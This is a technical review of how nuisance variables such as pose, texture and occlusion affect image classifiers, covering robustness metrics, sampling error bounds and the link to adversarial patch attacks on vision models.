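# Measuring how nuisance variables affect image classifiers, and what the measurements say about adversarial patches

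## Nuisance variables, classifiers and adversarial patches

A nuisance variable is a factor that changes an image without changing its correct label. For example, a car is still a car when it faces the other way or when a lamp post hides one of its doors. An image classifier's output should stay the same under such changes, and a body of research measures how far it does. An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker can set freely to cause a wrong output. Although work on nuisance variables is mostly about reliability and work on patches is mostly about security, both concern how much a classifier's decision depends on aspects of the image that should not determine it.

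### What a classifier outputs

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and returns a label from a fixed list. Many of the best-studied classifiers are neural networks that learned their labels from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, "banana" and "school bus" among them. For every category the network computes a score, and its last step, the softmax layer, turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the score for category $k$, the probability of category $c$ given the image $x$ is

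$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier labels the image with the most probable category, and its confidence in a label is that label's probability.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so raising the probability of one category lowers the total for the others, and a picture of something not on the list still gets a full set of probabilities. Confidence in the correct label can drop, for example from 0.95 to 0.55, without causing an error, because the classifier makes an error only when another label has a higher probability. A confidence of 0.99 does not mean that the classifier is right 99 times in 100.

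### What makes a variable a nuisance

*Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2016) proposes a probabilistic framework for measuring these effects. It defines a nuisance as any deformation that doesn't change the true label, such as a geometric distortion, an occlusion or a change of lighting. *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a later benchmark, lists six specific factors that vary strongly in real photographs: the object's shape, 3D pose and texture, the surrounding context, the weather and occlusion.

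Pose is perhaps the starkest example. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 street-scene objects at random positions and angles. Google's Inception-v3 classifier recognised a school bus from the front but failed when the bus was flipped over or too close to the camera. For the median object, it labelled only 3.09% of the random poses correctly. That figure gives an upside-down bus far from the camera the same weight as a bus about to drive past, so how bad the result is depends on which poses one thinks are worth counting.

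To test occlusion, Zhao and colleagues pasted cut-out animals, plants and people over their test objects, hiding 40 to 60% of each one without changing its correct label. To test texture, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, replaced the texture of a cat in a photograph with elephant skin. People still see a cat, but ResNet-50, a standard network, assigned "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and none of its three most likely labels was a kind of cat.

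Background is a difficult nuisance variable because it doesn't determine the correct label but can correlate with it. A boat on a trailer in a car park is still a boat, but most photographs of boats include water, so a classifier can do well by learning to recognize water. Alcorn and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers could label some images correctly after the object had been removed, and they rendered their own objects on a plain background to keep this effect out of the results.

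The boat also shows that two definitions of a nuisance can conflict. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) defines a nuisance as a random variable that affects the image and is statistically independent of the label. By that definition, water is not a nuisance in a collection where boats come with water. It is a nuisance by the definition at the top of this section, which concerns what happens when somebody changes the factor, because removing the water leaves the boat in place. The two definitions agree as long as the factor and the label are independent in the data. When they are correlated, a classifier can learn the correlation and then fail on the car park image. Achille and Soatto themselves list protection against such spurious correlations among the reasons for wanting a classifier to ignore nuisances.

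Whether a factor is a nuisance depends on the task, whichever definition is used. Texture is a nuisance in telling cats from elephants, but a classifier needs it to tell velvet from denim, since a piece of cloth has no outline of its own. One classifier may face both situations, because ImageNet has a category for velvet as well as several for cats. Similarly, the angle of a car is a nuisance for a program that has to name the object, but a pose-estimation program has to work it out. Zhao and colleagues test both kinds of program and find that the damage a given factor does varies with the task, which they attribute to different tasks relying on different visual cues. *Visual Representations* (Soatto and Chiuso, 2014) argues more generally that the task determines which factors are nuisances, and that without a task, nothing interesting can be said about what a good representation of an image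 would leave out.

A nuisance variable can also be changed so much that the object is no longer recognizable, as when heavy snow turns a car into a white mound. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to add weather and style changes in graded amounts, and it needed an automatic filter to remove images that no longer showed the object. Without the filter, some of the errors counted against the classifier would have come from the generator.

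### Average case and worst case

Suppose a small black square is equally likely to land in any of ten places on an image. Classifier A gives the correct label a confidence of 0.95 for nine of the places. For the tenth, it gives the correct label 0.05 and a wrong label 0.90. Classifier B gives the correct label a confidence of 0.60 wherever the square lands.

Average robustness is the mean confidence in the correct label over the variations. For A it is (9 × 0.95 + 0.05) / 10 = 0.86, and for B it is 0.60. A classifier has worst-case robustness if its label stays correct under every variation in the set. B meets this standard and A doesn't, so the two standards rank the classifiers differently, though both are valid.

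The average also depends on the prior, the probabilities that the evaluator assigns to the variations. If the square lands in the tenth place only once in a hundred times, A's average rises to 0.94, but its worst case doesn't change. Which measure to use therefore depends on how the variation arises. The average is informative if the variation comes from dirt on a lens, but close to useless if someone can try all ten places and keep the one that works.

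This also happens with a real classifier. Fawzi and Frossard tested a network for handwritten digits whose average robustness to mild geometric distortions was 0.96. They still found mild distortions that made the network classify a 2 as a 7, an 8 or a 3, even though a person could easily read the distorted digit.

A single average also hides the point at which a classifier starts to fail. Dünkel and colleagues define an image's failure point as the smallest amount of a change, such as added snow, at which the classifier gets that image wrong. They compared more than 40 classifiers under 14 kinds of change at five levels of severity, and found that the ranking of the classifiers could shift with both the kind of change and its severity. Someone who expects light snow might therefore reasonably choose a different model from someone who expects a blizzard, and an average over all five levels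 would be a poor guide for either.

When an adversary can choose the values of nuisance variables, those values become options for an attack. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the pose experiments of Alcorn and colleagues this way. It places them on the boundary between natural variation and attack, with the possible poses as the adversary's "strategy space".

### The patch threat model

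A threat model is a statement of what an attacker may do. In the patch threat model, as Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025), in *PatchDEMUX*, set it out, the attacker may give the pixels any values at all, but only inside a restricted region, which can lie anywhere on the image. In symbols, the attacked image is

$$r \circ x + (1 - r) \circ x',$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is any other image of the same size, $r$ is a grid with 0 inside the region and 1 outside it, and $\circ$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Outside the region the original survives untouched, and inside it nothing of the original is left. The size of the region sets the strength of the attacker.

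In the older and more familiar kind of attack, the attacker may change every pixel, but only by an amount too small for a person to notice. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, for example, the attacker might shift all 50,176 pixels by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An attacker with a 50 × 50 patch can change 2,500 pixels however they like, about 5% of the image, and leaves the rest alone.

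The patch is less stealthy but more practical than an attack that needs access to every pixel. It can be a printed sticker, whereas the other kind of attack is usually infeasible outside the computer, according to Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*. There are exceptions, since other researchers had already made a 3D-printed turtle, with only subtle alterations to its surface, that a classifier labelled a rifle. The patch's visibility may not hinder the attacker much, because many systems run with nobody checking each image, and a passer-by who notices an odd sticker may take it for art.

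Adversarial patches in this sense date from December 2017. Forerunners included spectacle frames that fooled face recognition and stickers that made classifiers misread stop signs, but the spectacles worked only for the face they were made for. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) produced a universal patch, one that works on many different images, including scenes the attacker has never seen. They optimised it over many images, positions and rotations at once. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the printed patch was placed beside the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. A month later, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) showed in *LaVAN* that visible noise on about 2% of the pixels could be enough to fool a classifier, even when it covered no part of the main object,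 though they worked only with digital images and did not test printed patches. Later defences include certified ones such as *PatchCleanser* (2021), which can prove for some images that no patch of a stated size will change the output.

### Measuring an attack

The toaster sticker is a targeted attack, in which the attacker wants one chosen wrong label. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so it is easier: any result that meets the targeted goal also meets the untargeted one.

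The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, the share of images, correctly classified without a patch, that the classifier gets wrong with it. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N_{cc}} \sum_{i=1}^{N_{cc}} [\hat{y}_i \neq y_i],$$

where $N_{cc}$ is the number of images that the classifier gets right without a patch, $y_i$ is the correct label of image $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the label it receives with the patch on, and the bracket counts 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. They compute it separately for each position of the patch, so a rate belongs to a patch at a place and not to the patch alone.

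The attack success rate counts only images that were classified correctly without the patch, and this restriction can change the result substantially. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 images right, and a patch makes it misclassify 200 of those 800. The attack success rate is 25%. Counting errors on all 1,000 patched images would instead give about 400 errors, or 40%, but half of those errors would have occurred without the patch.

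The definition of success matters just as much. Karmon and colleagues made patches for 14 target labels and put each of them on 100 new images. When the patches were restricted to valid pixel values, the classifier gave a wrong label in 78.9% of cases and the chosen label in 74.1%, but it gave the chosen label with a confidence of at least 0.9 in only 28.3%. Any of these figures could fairly be reported as the success rate. Some papers, including *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025), report the rates for any wrong label and for the chosen label side by side, which makes their results easier to interpret.

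### From harmless changes to attacks

Fawzi and Frossard also covered parts of celebrity portraits with plain black rectangles, looking for placements that made a face recognition network name the wrong person. In many cases, a fairly small box over the nose was enough. They took this to suggest that the network relies heavily on the nose, and warned that intruders could exploit the weakness.

That warning raises the question of whether an attacker can use an adversarial patch to exploit a region of an image where a harmless change alters the classifier's decision.

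A black rectangle is by definition a patch, so if one flips the label of an image, an attacker who is content with any wrong label can use it. But this covers only that image and that position. It doesn't show whether the same region is a good place for a patch on other images, whether it helps an attacker who wants a particular label, or what to expect in regions where the rectangle only lowers the classifier's confidence or has no effect.

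Kimhi and colleagues remark that earlier benchmarks offered only sparse evidence for the intuition that a patch does more harm over the object than over the background. The first adversarial patches do not obviously support it either. Those of Karmon and colleagues fooled the classifier from a corner of the picture, away from the object, where one would expect a black square of the same size to change very little.

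The two founding papers on adversarial patches disagree about why patches work. Brown and colleagues believe that a patch succeeds because it is far more salient to the network than any real object. If so, what the patch covers should hardly matter. Karmon and colleagues doubted this. They computed which pixels would have to change to restore the correct label, and a good part of the change fell outside the patch, in some cases nearly all of it. This evidence is indirect and comes from a handful of images. But if a patch succeeds partly by disrupting how the network processes the rest of the image, then a map of the regions the network depends on might help show where an attacker should place the patch.

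## Defining a nuisance and computing average robustness

Mapping the regions a network depends on requires many measurements of how much confidence a classifier keeps in the correct label when the image varies. Fawzi and Frossard summarized this confidence as a single number. An evaluator chooses the variations, decides how likely each one is, applies a random selection of them to each test image, and averages the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to decide how likely each variation is and to know how far to trust the average.

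### From one image to a score

The nuisance space $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of all variations under test, and each variation $\theta$ is a short list of numbers. A rotation needs one number, the angle. An affine transformation, which can shift, rotate, stretch and slant a picture at once, needs six. A black rectangle needs four, the coordinates of two opposite corners.

Let $T_\theta x$ be the image $x$ after variation $\theta$, and $\ell(x)$ its correct label. The robustness of the classifier on that one image is its mean confidence in the correct label,

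$$\mu_{\mathcal{T}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p_{\mathcal{T}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,p(\ell(x) \mid T_\theta x)\,\big],$$

where $p_{\mathcal{T}}(\theta \mid x)$ is the prior, which may differ from image to image. The robustness of the classifier as a whole is the mean of these scores over the images it is likely to meet, whose distribution is $p_d$:

$$\rho_{\mathcal{T}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_d}\big[\,\mu_{\mathcal{T}}(x)\,\big].$$

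Both numbers lie between 0 and 1. Nobody can compute them exactly, because the variations are usually infinite in number and the images far outnumber any test set. The evaluator therefore draws $M$ images at random, draws $N$ variations for each, and takes plain averages:

$$\hat\mu_{\mathcal{T}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(\ell(x) \mid T_{\theta_i} x), \qquad \hat\rho_{\mathcal{T}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \hat\mu_{\mathcal{T}}(x_j).$$

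This is a Monte Carlo estimate, and it requires $M \times N$ runs of the classifier. Random draws suit large nuisance spaces because the accuracy of a random sample doesn't depend on the number of parameters. A grid with ten settings for each of the six affine parameters would require a million versions of every image. With a single parameter, a grid can require fewer runs than random draws. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, found that five equally spaced levels of JPEG compression did about as well as twenty random ones, though they were estimating the spread of a network's outputs, not an average.

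The score averages confidence, so it can be well below 1 for a classifier that never makes an error. It also includes images that the classifier gets wrong even when they are unaltered.

### Choosing the prior

For handwritten digits, Fawzi and Frossard used a Gaussian prior over the six affine parameters, centred on the transformation that leaves the picture alone. They wanted the prior to favour transformations that hardly change how the digit looks, so they needed a measure of change in appearance. Fawzi and Frossard take it from a 6 × 6 matrix $G$ that records how quickly the picture changes as the parameters move. Writing $\mathbf{1}$ for "no transformation", the squared change is approximately

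$$d(\mathbf{1},\theta)^2 = (\theta - \mathbf{1})^{\top} G\,(\theta - \mathbf{1}),$$

and the prior is proportional to $e^{-\alpha d^2}$, which they write as a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma = (\alpha G)^{-1}$. (A Gaussian density has a factor of ½ in the exponent, which their derivation omits, so anyone repeating the test has to check which of the two variances the code uses.) The number $\alpha$ sets the scale. Lowering it from 100 to 10 makes the typical change in appearance about 3.2 times as large, since the distance grows with the square root of the variance.

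This prior depends on the image. Rotating a perfectly round 0 does not change how it looks, so the prior allows large rotations of it but only small rotations of a 1. The test therefore compares digits at equal changes in appearance rather than at equal angles. That is reasonable for studying networks in general, but a prior on the angle itself would be better for someone who is buying a mail-sorting machine and knows how crookedly envelopes tend to arrive.

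For photographs, Fawzi and Frossard used a more flexible distortion. They divided each image into cells and gave every cell its own affine transformation, which they controlled by moving a grid of points. The picture would break up if the points moved independently, so the prior is a Gaussian in which the correlation between two points decays with the distance between them. Neighbouring points therefore tend to move together, and the image deforms smoothly. If each point's displacement in a given direction has a standard deviation of 3 pixels, the difference between two neighbours' displacements has a standard deviation of 4.2 pixels when they are independent, but 1.3 pixels when their correlation is 0.9.

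A prior can differ greatly from its description. Fawzi and Frossard wanted their prior for black rectangles over faces to penalise the number of covered pixels, $O$, and they give it as proportional to $e^{-O/\sigma^2}$ with $\sigma = 2000$. This formula makes covering a whole 224 × 224 image only about 1% less likely than covering none of it. Either the printed formula differs from the one they used, or the penalty had almost no effect.

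The choice of prior can outweigh any difference between classifiers. Fawzi and Frossard's simplest digit network scores 0.90 at $\alpha = 100$, 0.76 at $\alpha = 50$ and 0.30 at $\alpha = 10$. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of robustness to random noise, reports a similar range for a ResNet-18 that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The network kept the correct label 97.6% of the time under weak uniform noise and 47.1% of the time when the noise was four times as strong. At that higher setting, replacing the uniform noise with Laplace noise, which has more extreme values, lowered the figure to 29.8%. A robustness score of 0.76 is therefore meaningless without the nuisance space and the prior, including the prior's scale. The 2016 ImageNet scores don't meet this requirement because neither the paper nor its supplement gives the number of control points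 or the size of their movements.

### Learning the nuisance space from data

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, proposed a model of natural variation, a function that takes an image and a parameter and returns the image under different conditions. For a rotation or a rectangle, this function can be written as a formula. Weather such as snowfall has no formula, so they trained a generative network on unlabelled images to learn the function. They used these models mainly to train more robust classifiers, but the same models can supply the variations for a test. They also found that a model learned on one dataset could be applied to others, and that models could be chained to produce more than one kind of change at once.

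Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs of images in which one is an altered version of the other, such as the same room under two lamps. They train a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to describe the alteration with a short code $z$ and to apply any such code to a new image. If $g(z, x)$ is the image that results, the learned nuisance space is

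$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \{\, g(z,x) : \lVert z \rVert \le \epsilon \,\}.$$

The ball of permitted codes is the set used for worst-case tests. The average-robustness formula is the same as before, with $z$ in place of $\theta$ and a probability distribution over the codes as the prior.

A learned nuisance space may not match the real one, so Wong and Kolter define two checks that use pairs of real images, an original and an altered version. The first measures the distance from the real altered image to the closest image in the learned space, which shows whether the space contains what it should. A space of all possible images would pass, so the second tests whether the altered image is likely under the prior. In their summary table, they measure this by the expected error of a random image from the space. For changes in room lighting, the closest image had an error of 0.006 and a random one 0.049.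 They also prove that training the autoencoder well limits both errors.

Neither check establishes that the object keeps its label. Dünkel and colleagues made their snow and style changes with small add-ons to an image generator. They trained a separate add-on for each category and each change, and had people label a sample of the output. Their automatic filter removed 88% of the images that had lost their object and wrongly removed 12% of the good ones. An earlier filter, which matched images to text, removed 90% of the images that had lost their object but also 36% of the good ones. The wrongly removed images tended to be the difficult ones, so the earlier filter made a classifier appear more robust than it was. Dünkel and colleagues also warn that an add-on trained to produce snow can introduce other changes that go with snow in the generator's training data, so an error may not be due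 to the snow.

Learning also makes the choice of prior harder to see. An evaluator can argue about whether a 20-degree rotation is realistic, but the codes in a learned space have no such units. How likely the prior makes a given change depends largely on how often it occurred in whatever images someone collected.

### How many images a score needs

Fawzi and Frossard prove that the estimate $\hat\rho_{\mathcal{T}}$ lies within $t$ of the true value with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

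$$M \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

The proof treats each image's average score as one draw of a number between 0 and 1 and applies Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how likely the mean of independent, bounded quantities is to differ from its expected value by more than a given amount. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, $\ln(40)/0.005 = 737.8$, so 738 images are enough. At the same confidence, the error is at most 0.096 for the 200 images in the ImageNet test and at most 0.043 for the 1,000 images in the test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Halving the error bound requires four times as many images.

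The number of variations per image, $N$, doesn't appear in this bound. Fawzi and Frossard add a second one for priors that are the same for every image. In that case, they state, it is enough that

$$NM \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2},$$

and they conclude that $N$ and $M$ of about 100 each give very accurate estimates. By the bound on $NM$, such a test would have an error of at most 0.014. The bound on $M$ alone guarantees only 0.136.

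The bound on $NM$ is wrong as stated. The following counterexample was derived for this report, not taken from a published correction. A classifier that gives the correct label a confidence of 0.9 on half of all images and 0.1 on the other half, whatever the variation, has a robustness of 0.5. If it is tested on a single image, the estimate is 0.9 or 0.1, depending on which image was drawn. The error is therefore 0.4 however many variations are used, but the bound implies that 738 variations of that image would bring it below 0.05 with 95% confidence. In general, as the number of variations of a single image grows, the estimate converges to the score of that image, $\mu_{\mathcal{T}}(x_1)$, and not to the score of the classifier.

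The proof's mistake is to treat all $NM$ confidences as independent because the variations are drawn independently of the images. The $N$ confidences from one image all depend on that image, so they all tend to be low if it is hard to classify. The bound on $NM$ holds when $N = 1$, where it is identical to the bound on $M$. The bound on $M$ is sound if every image gets its own random variations. If an evaluator reuses one set of variations for all the images, an unusually harsh set lowers every score.

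A formula for the variance of the estimate shows what extra variations do achieve:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\rho_{\mathcal{T}}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_{\mathcal{T}}(x))}{M} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(x)]}{MN}.$$

Here $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance of the confidence across the variations of one image. Increasing $N$ shrinks only the second term. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same split for tests of language models, with questions in place of images and repeated answers in place of variations. He warns against computing an error from all the answers pooled together, because answers to the same question are not independent, which is also why the bound on $NM$ fails. Ignoring dependence can greatly understate the error. On one reading-comprehension test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent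 and 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages.

Suppose image scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, and confidence has a standard deviation of 0.2 across the variations of a typical image. With 200 images and one variation each, the 95% margin of error is about 0.050. Using a hundred variations of each image takes a hundred times as many runs but reduces the margin only to 0.042. The same 20,000 runs on 20,000 different images, with one variation each, would reduce it to 0.005. An evaluator who only wants the classifier's score should therefore use as many images as possible and few variations of each. Many variations per image are useful for studying individual images, such as when searching for the variations that cause errors.

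### The 2016 scores

For the MNIST test, Fawzi and Frossard trained two small networks, CNN-1 with one hidden layer and CNN-2 with two, and added three techniques that often improve accuracy. Dropout switches off each unit of the last layer with probability one half during training. Data augmentation slightly shifted a random 10% of the training digits. A spatial transformer is an extra network that estimates six affine parameters from the image and uses them to transform it before classification. Fawzi and Frossard say that augmentation lowered accuracy, which fits their numbers only if each row of the table also includes the techniques in the rows above it. Each cell lists CNN-1 first, then CNN-2.

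| Technique added | Test error (%) | Robustness, mild (α = 100) | Robustness, medium (α = 50) | Robustness, severe (α = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain network) | 1.26 / 1.16 | 0.90 / 0.94 | 0.76 / 0.83 | 0.30 / 0.36 |
| Dropout | 0.88 / 0.68 | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.31 / 0.37 |
| Data augmentation | 1.04 / 1.09 | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.44 / 0.48 |
| Spatial transformer | 0.93 / 0.79 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.53 |

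Dropout cut the error of CNN-2 from 1.16% to 0.68% but left its robustness to mild transformations almost unchanged, at 0.94 and 0.93. Fawzi and Frossard concluded that accuracy and robustness are different properties, because the test digits resemble the training digits and contain few of the distortions that the robustness test applies. Augmentation raised both error and robustness.

Whether these differences exceed the sampling error depends on how much the scores vary between images, which Fawzi and Frossard don't report. But a quantity between 0 and 1 with mean $\rho$ has a variance of at most $\rho(1-\rho)$, so the standard error of a score is at most $\sqrt{\hat\rho(1-\hat\rho)/M}$. Miller notes that this formula tends to overstate the error when scores are fractions, which makes it a cautious test here. For two networks with scores of 0.94 and 0.93 on 1,000 digits each, it gives a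 95% margin of about 0.02 for the difference. The effect of dropout is well inside that margin, so the data are consistent with what Fawzi and Frossard call "barely any effect", but they don't rule out a small effect in either direction.

Under medium and severe transformations, the spatial transformer gains between 0.07 and 0.22 over the plain networks, which is well outside the margin. Its gain of 0.02 for CNN-2 under mild transformations is borderline. CNN-2 also beats CNN-1 by more than the margin at all three settings. The margin does not account for chance variation between training runs, which could shift a score no matter how many digits are in the test.

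On ImageNet, with 200 images and 100 variations of each, the scores for piecewise affine distortion were 0.62 for VGG-CNN-S, 0.68 for VGG-16 and VGG-19, and 0.67 for GoogLeNet. VGG-CNN-S has substantially fewer layers than the others, and Fawzi and Frossard take its lower score as further evidence that depth improves robustness. However, the largest gap, 0.06 between VGG-CNN-S and the other two VGG networks, is smaller than the cautious margin of 0.09 for the difference.

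The gap may still be real. If all four networks faced the same 200 images, they should be compared image by image, as Miller recommends, because an image that is hard for one network tends to be hard for another. A gap of 0.06 then passes the 95% test if the per-image differences have a standard deviation below about 0.43, which is probably true of networks trained on the same photographs. The difference of 0.01 between GoogLeNet and the two larger VGG networks would need a standard deviation below 0.07, so it is probably noise. Even if VGG-CNN-S is really less robust, this is weak evidence about the effect of depth, because the four networks also differ in other ways.

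A bigger problem with the ImageNet scores is that they have no baseline. On MNIST, the plain networks misclassify about 1% of untouched digits, so a score of 0.36 must be almost entirely due to the distortions. On ImageNet, which is much harder, a score of 0.68 means that the distortions had very little effect if the network's confidence in the correct label averages 0.70 on untouched photographs, but a large effect if it averages 0.95. Fawzi and Frossard conclude that state-of-the-art networks are "only mildly robust", but without the confidence on untouched images, readers can't tell from their table whether a network is sensitive to the distortions or simply inaccurate.

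### Scores for newer models

Recent studies usually count correct labels instead of averaging confidence, so their results are not directly comparable with the 2016 scores. The closest recent test to piecewise affine distortion is the elastic distortion used by Liu and colleagues, who also report accuracy on the untouched ImageNet images. Elastic distortion lowered accuracy from 68.4% to 63.5% for a classifier built on OpenAI's CLIP, and from 86.6% to 85.0% for one built on Meta's DINOv2. The CLIP figure cannot be compared with the 2016 scores, although it is similar, because the quantity and the prior are both different. The CLIP classifier already mislabelled 31.6% of the untouched images, and elastic distortion added about five percentage points to that error rate. Frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy more, by 9.4 points for CLIP and 3.7 for DINOv2.

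The study dates from 2026, but CLIP was introduced in 2021 and DINOv2 in 2023. Zhang and colleagues also trained established designs, such as ResNet and the vision transformer, for their 2025 benchmark. These are new measurements of older kinds of model, and none repeats the 2016 test.

Dünkel and colleagues score networks against a baseline, AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012. They measure how much a network's error increases as the snow, fog or change of style gets stronger, and divide that by the increase for AlexNet. A lower score is better, and a score of 1 means the network is as fragile as AlexNet. Among networks of similar size and with the same training data, VMamba scored 0.574, ResNet-152 0.790, and an early vision transformer 0.926. DeiT3, a transformer with a more modern training recipe, scored 0.610, so the recipe mattered a great deal.

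Evaluators can also publish the whole accuracy curve. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) plots the accuracy of several small network designs as the rotation grows from 0 to 20 degrees. Accuracy falls roughly linearly, and the two steadiest designs are still above 0.62 at 20 degrees. Readers can use the curve to compute an average under their own prior, rather than having to accept the evaluator's.

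Zhang and colleagues use the measure closest to the formula for average robustness. They replace the confidence with a 1 if the label is correct and a 0 if it isn't, and they include only images that the classifier gets right without noise, arguing that resisting noise while giving the wrong answer isn't a meaningful kind of robustness. This is fair, but leaving out the other images can change which classifier looks better. Under weak uniform noise, their standard ResNet-18 keeps 97.6% of its correct labels, and a version trained on deliberately attacked images keeps 99.6%. However, the attack-trained version labels only 83.8% of the untouched images correctly, against 94.9% for the standard one. Multiplying the two rates, and ignoring the few wrong answers that noise happens to correct, gives an accuracy on all the noisy images of roughly 93% for the standard network and 84% for the attack-trained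 one. With noise four times as strong, the attack-trained network is ahead on both measures, and its accuracy on all images is about 80%, against 45% for the standard network.

Zhang and colleagues also report the share of images that keep their correct label in at least 99% of the random draws. For the standard network under weak noise, this share is 89.8%. So although the average is 97.6%, about one image in ten is misclassified in more than 1% of the draws.

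## Searching for the variations that cause errors

A high average robustness, such as the 0.96 of one digit network, doesn't show which variations cause the remaining errors. To find them, an evaluator can search for the smallest change that alters the classifier's label, the worst change within a fixed range, or a sample of changes that are both likely and harmful. These searches require very different amounts of computation, and each can miss failures that another would find.

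### The smallest change that alters the label

In *Manitest* (2015), Fawzi and Frossard measured how far they had to transform an image before a classifier changed its label. Pixel differences between the original and transformed images are a poor measure of this distance. Once a thin bar no longer overlaps its old position, moving it further doesn't increase the pixel difference, so a slight shift counts as much as a long shift with a rotation.

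Fawzi and Frossard therefore follow the image through its intermediate positions and add up the small pixel changes along the way. The transformed versions of an image together form a curved surface, or manifold, and the distance $d$ is the length of the shortest path along it. If $\mathbf{1}$ stands for "no transformation" and $f$ for the classifier's label, the score of an image is

$$\Delta(x) = \min_{\theta} \frac{d(\mathbf{1},\theta)}{\lVert x \rVert} \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(T_\theta x) \neq f(x),$$

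where $\lVert x \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. A higher score means a more robust classifier. The prior in their 2016 digit test uses a short-range approximation of the same distance.

Manitest lays a grid over the transformation parameters and classifies the image at each grid point, in order of estimated distance from the original image. It stops at the first point where the label changes, which is the closest such point on the grid, apart from errors in the distance estimates. The computation grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and the experiments used at most four. The search can also miss failures between grid points. The experiments used a rotation step of 9 degrees, so a failure at 4 degrees could go undetected.

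On handwritten digits, a convolutional network and a classifier built on fixed, hand-designed filters had nearly the same test error, 0.7% and 0.8%. The classifier with hand-designed filters was more robust to shifts (a score of 2.1 against 1.7) and slightly less robust to combined rotation and scaling (1.8 against 1.9). On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, a three-layer network had a much higher robustness score than a two-layer one, although its error was only slightly lower (22.7% against 25.0%). Even for the three-layer network, a barely visible transformation was enough to change the label of a typical image.

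*Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) replaced the grid with ManiFool. This method follows the classifier's gradient, the direction in which its output changes fastest, while staying on the manifold. On 1,000 digits with four parameters, ManiFool took 3.1 seconds per image and had an average score of 1.26, compared with 29.5 seconds and 1.25 for Manitest. With two parameters, the times were about equal, and ManiFool's transformations were 9% larger than Manitest's. ManiFool was fast enough to test ImageNet networks, but Kanbak and colleagues had no exhaustive search there to check the results against.

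They also measured how large a random transformation has to be before it changes the label half the time. This size correlated with the size of the smallest harmful transformation, but the networks ranked differently on the two measures.

The smallest change that causes an error is a single point in the nuisance space, so an evaluator who knows only that point can't tell whether the classifier fails in one narrow spot or in hundreds of places slightly further away. The change may also be improbable, since the distance measures how different the image looks, not how often such images occur.

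### The worst case within a fixed range

An evaluator who can specify which variations a classifier must withstand can limit the search to them. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) compared three ways of searching rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. Grid search tried all 775 combinations of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles. Worst-of-10 tried ten random transformations and kept the most harmful one. Gradient search started from a random transformation and took 200 steps, each in the direction that most increased the classifier's loss, a number that rises as confidence in the correct label falls.

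| Test | MNIST accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched images | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random transformation | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 random | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid search, 775 points | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On the two photograph collections, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as one random transformation. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for several images and found many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. On MNIST, they also found large flat areas where the gradient gives no direction to follow. The angles that fooled the ImageNet network were scattered, so it could misclassify an image at one angle, classify it correctly at a larger one, and misclassify it again at an even larger one.

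They therefore doubt that a gradient method such as ManiFool comes close to the true worst case. Kanbak and colleagues' four-parameter result suggests that it can, at least on digits. ManiFool has some advantages over the plain gradient search, because it adds momentum and an adaptive step size, tries several wrong labels in turn, and can continue until the label changes. It is still unclear whether ManiFool comes close on photographs, where the loss has more peaks.

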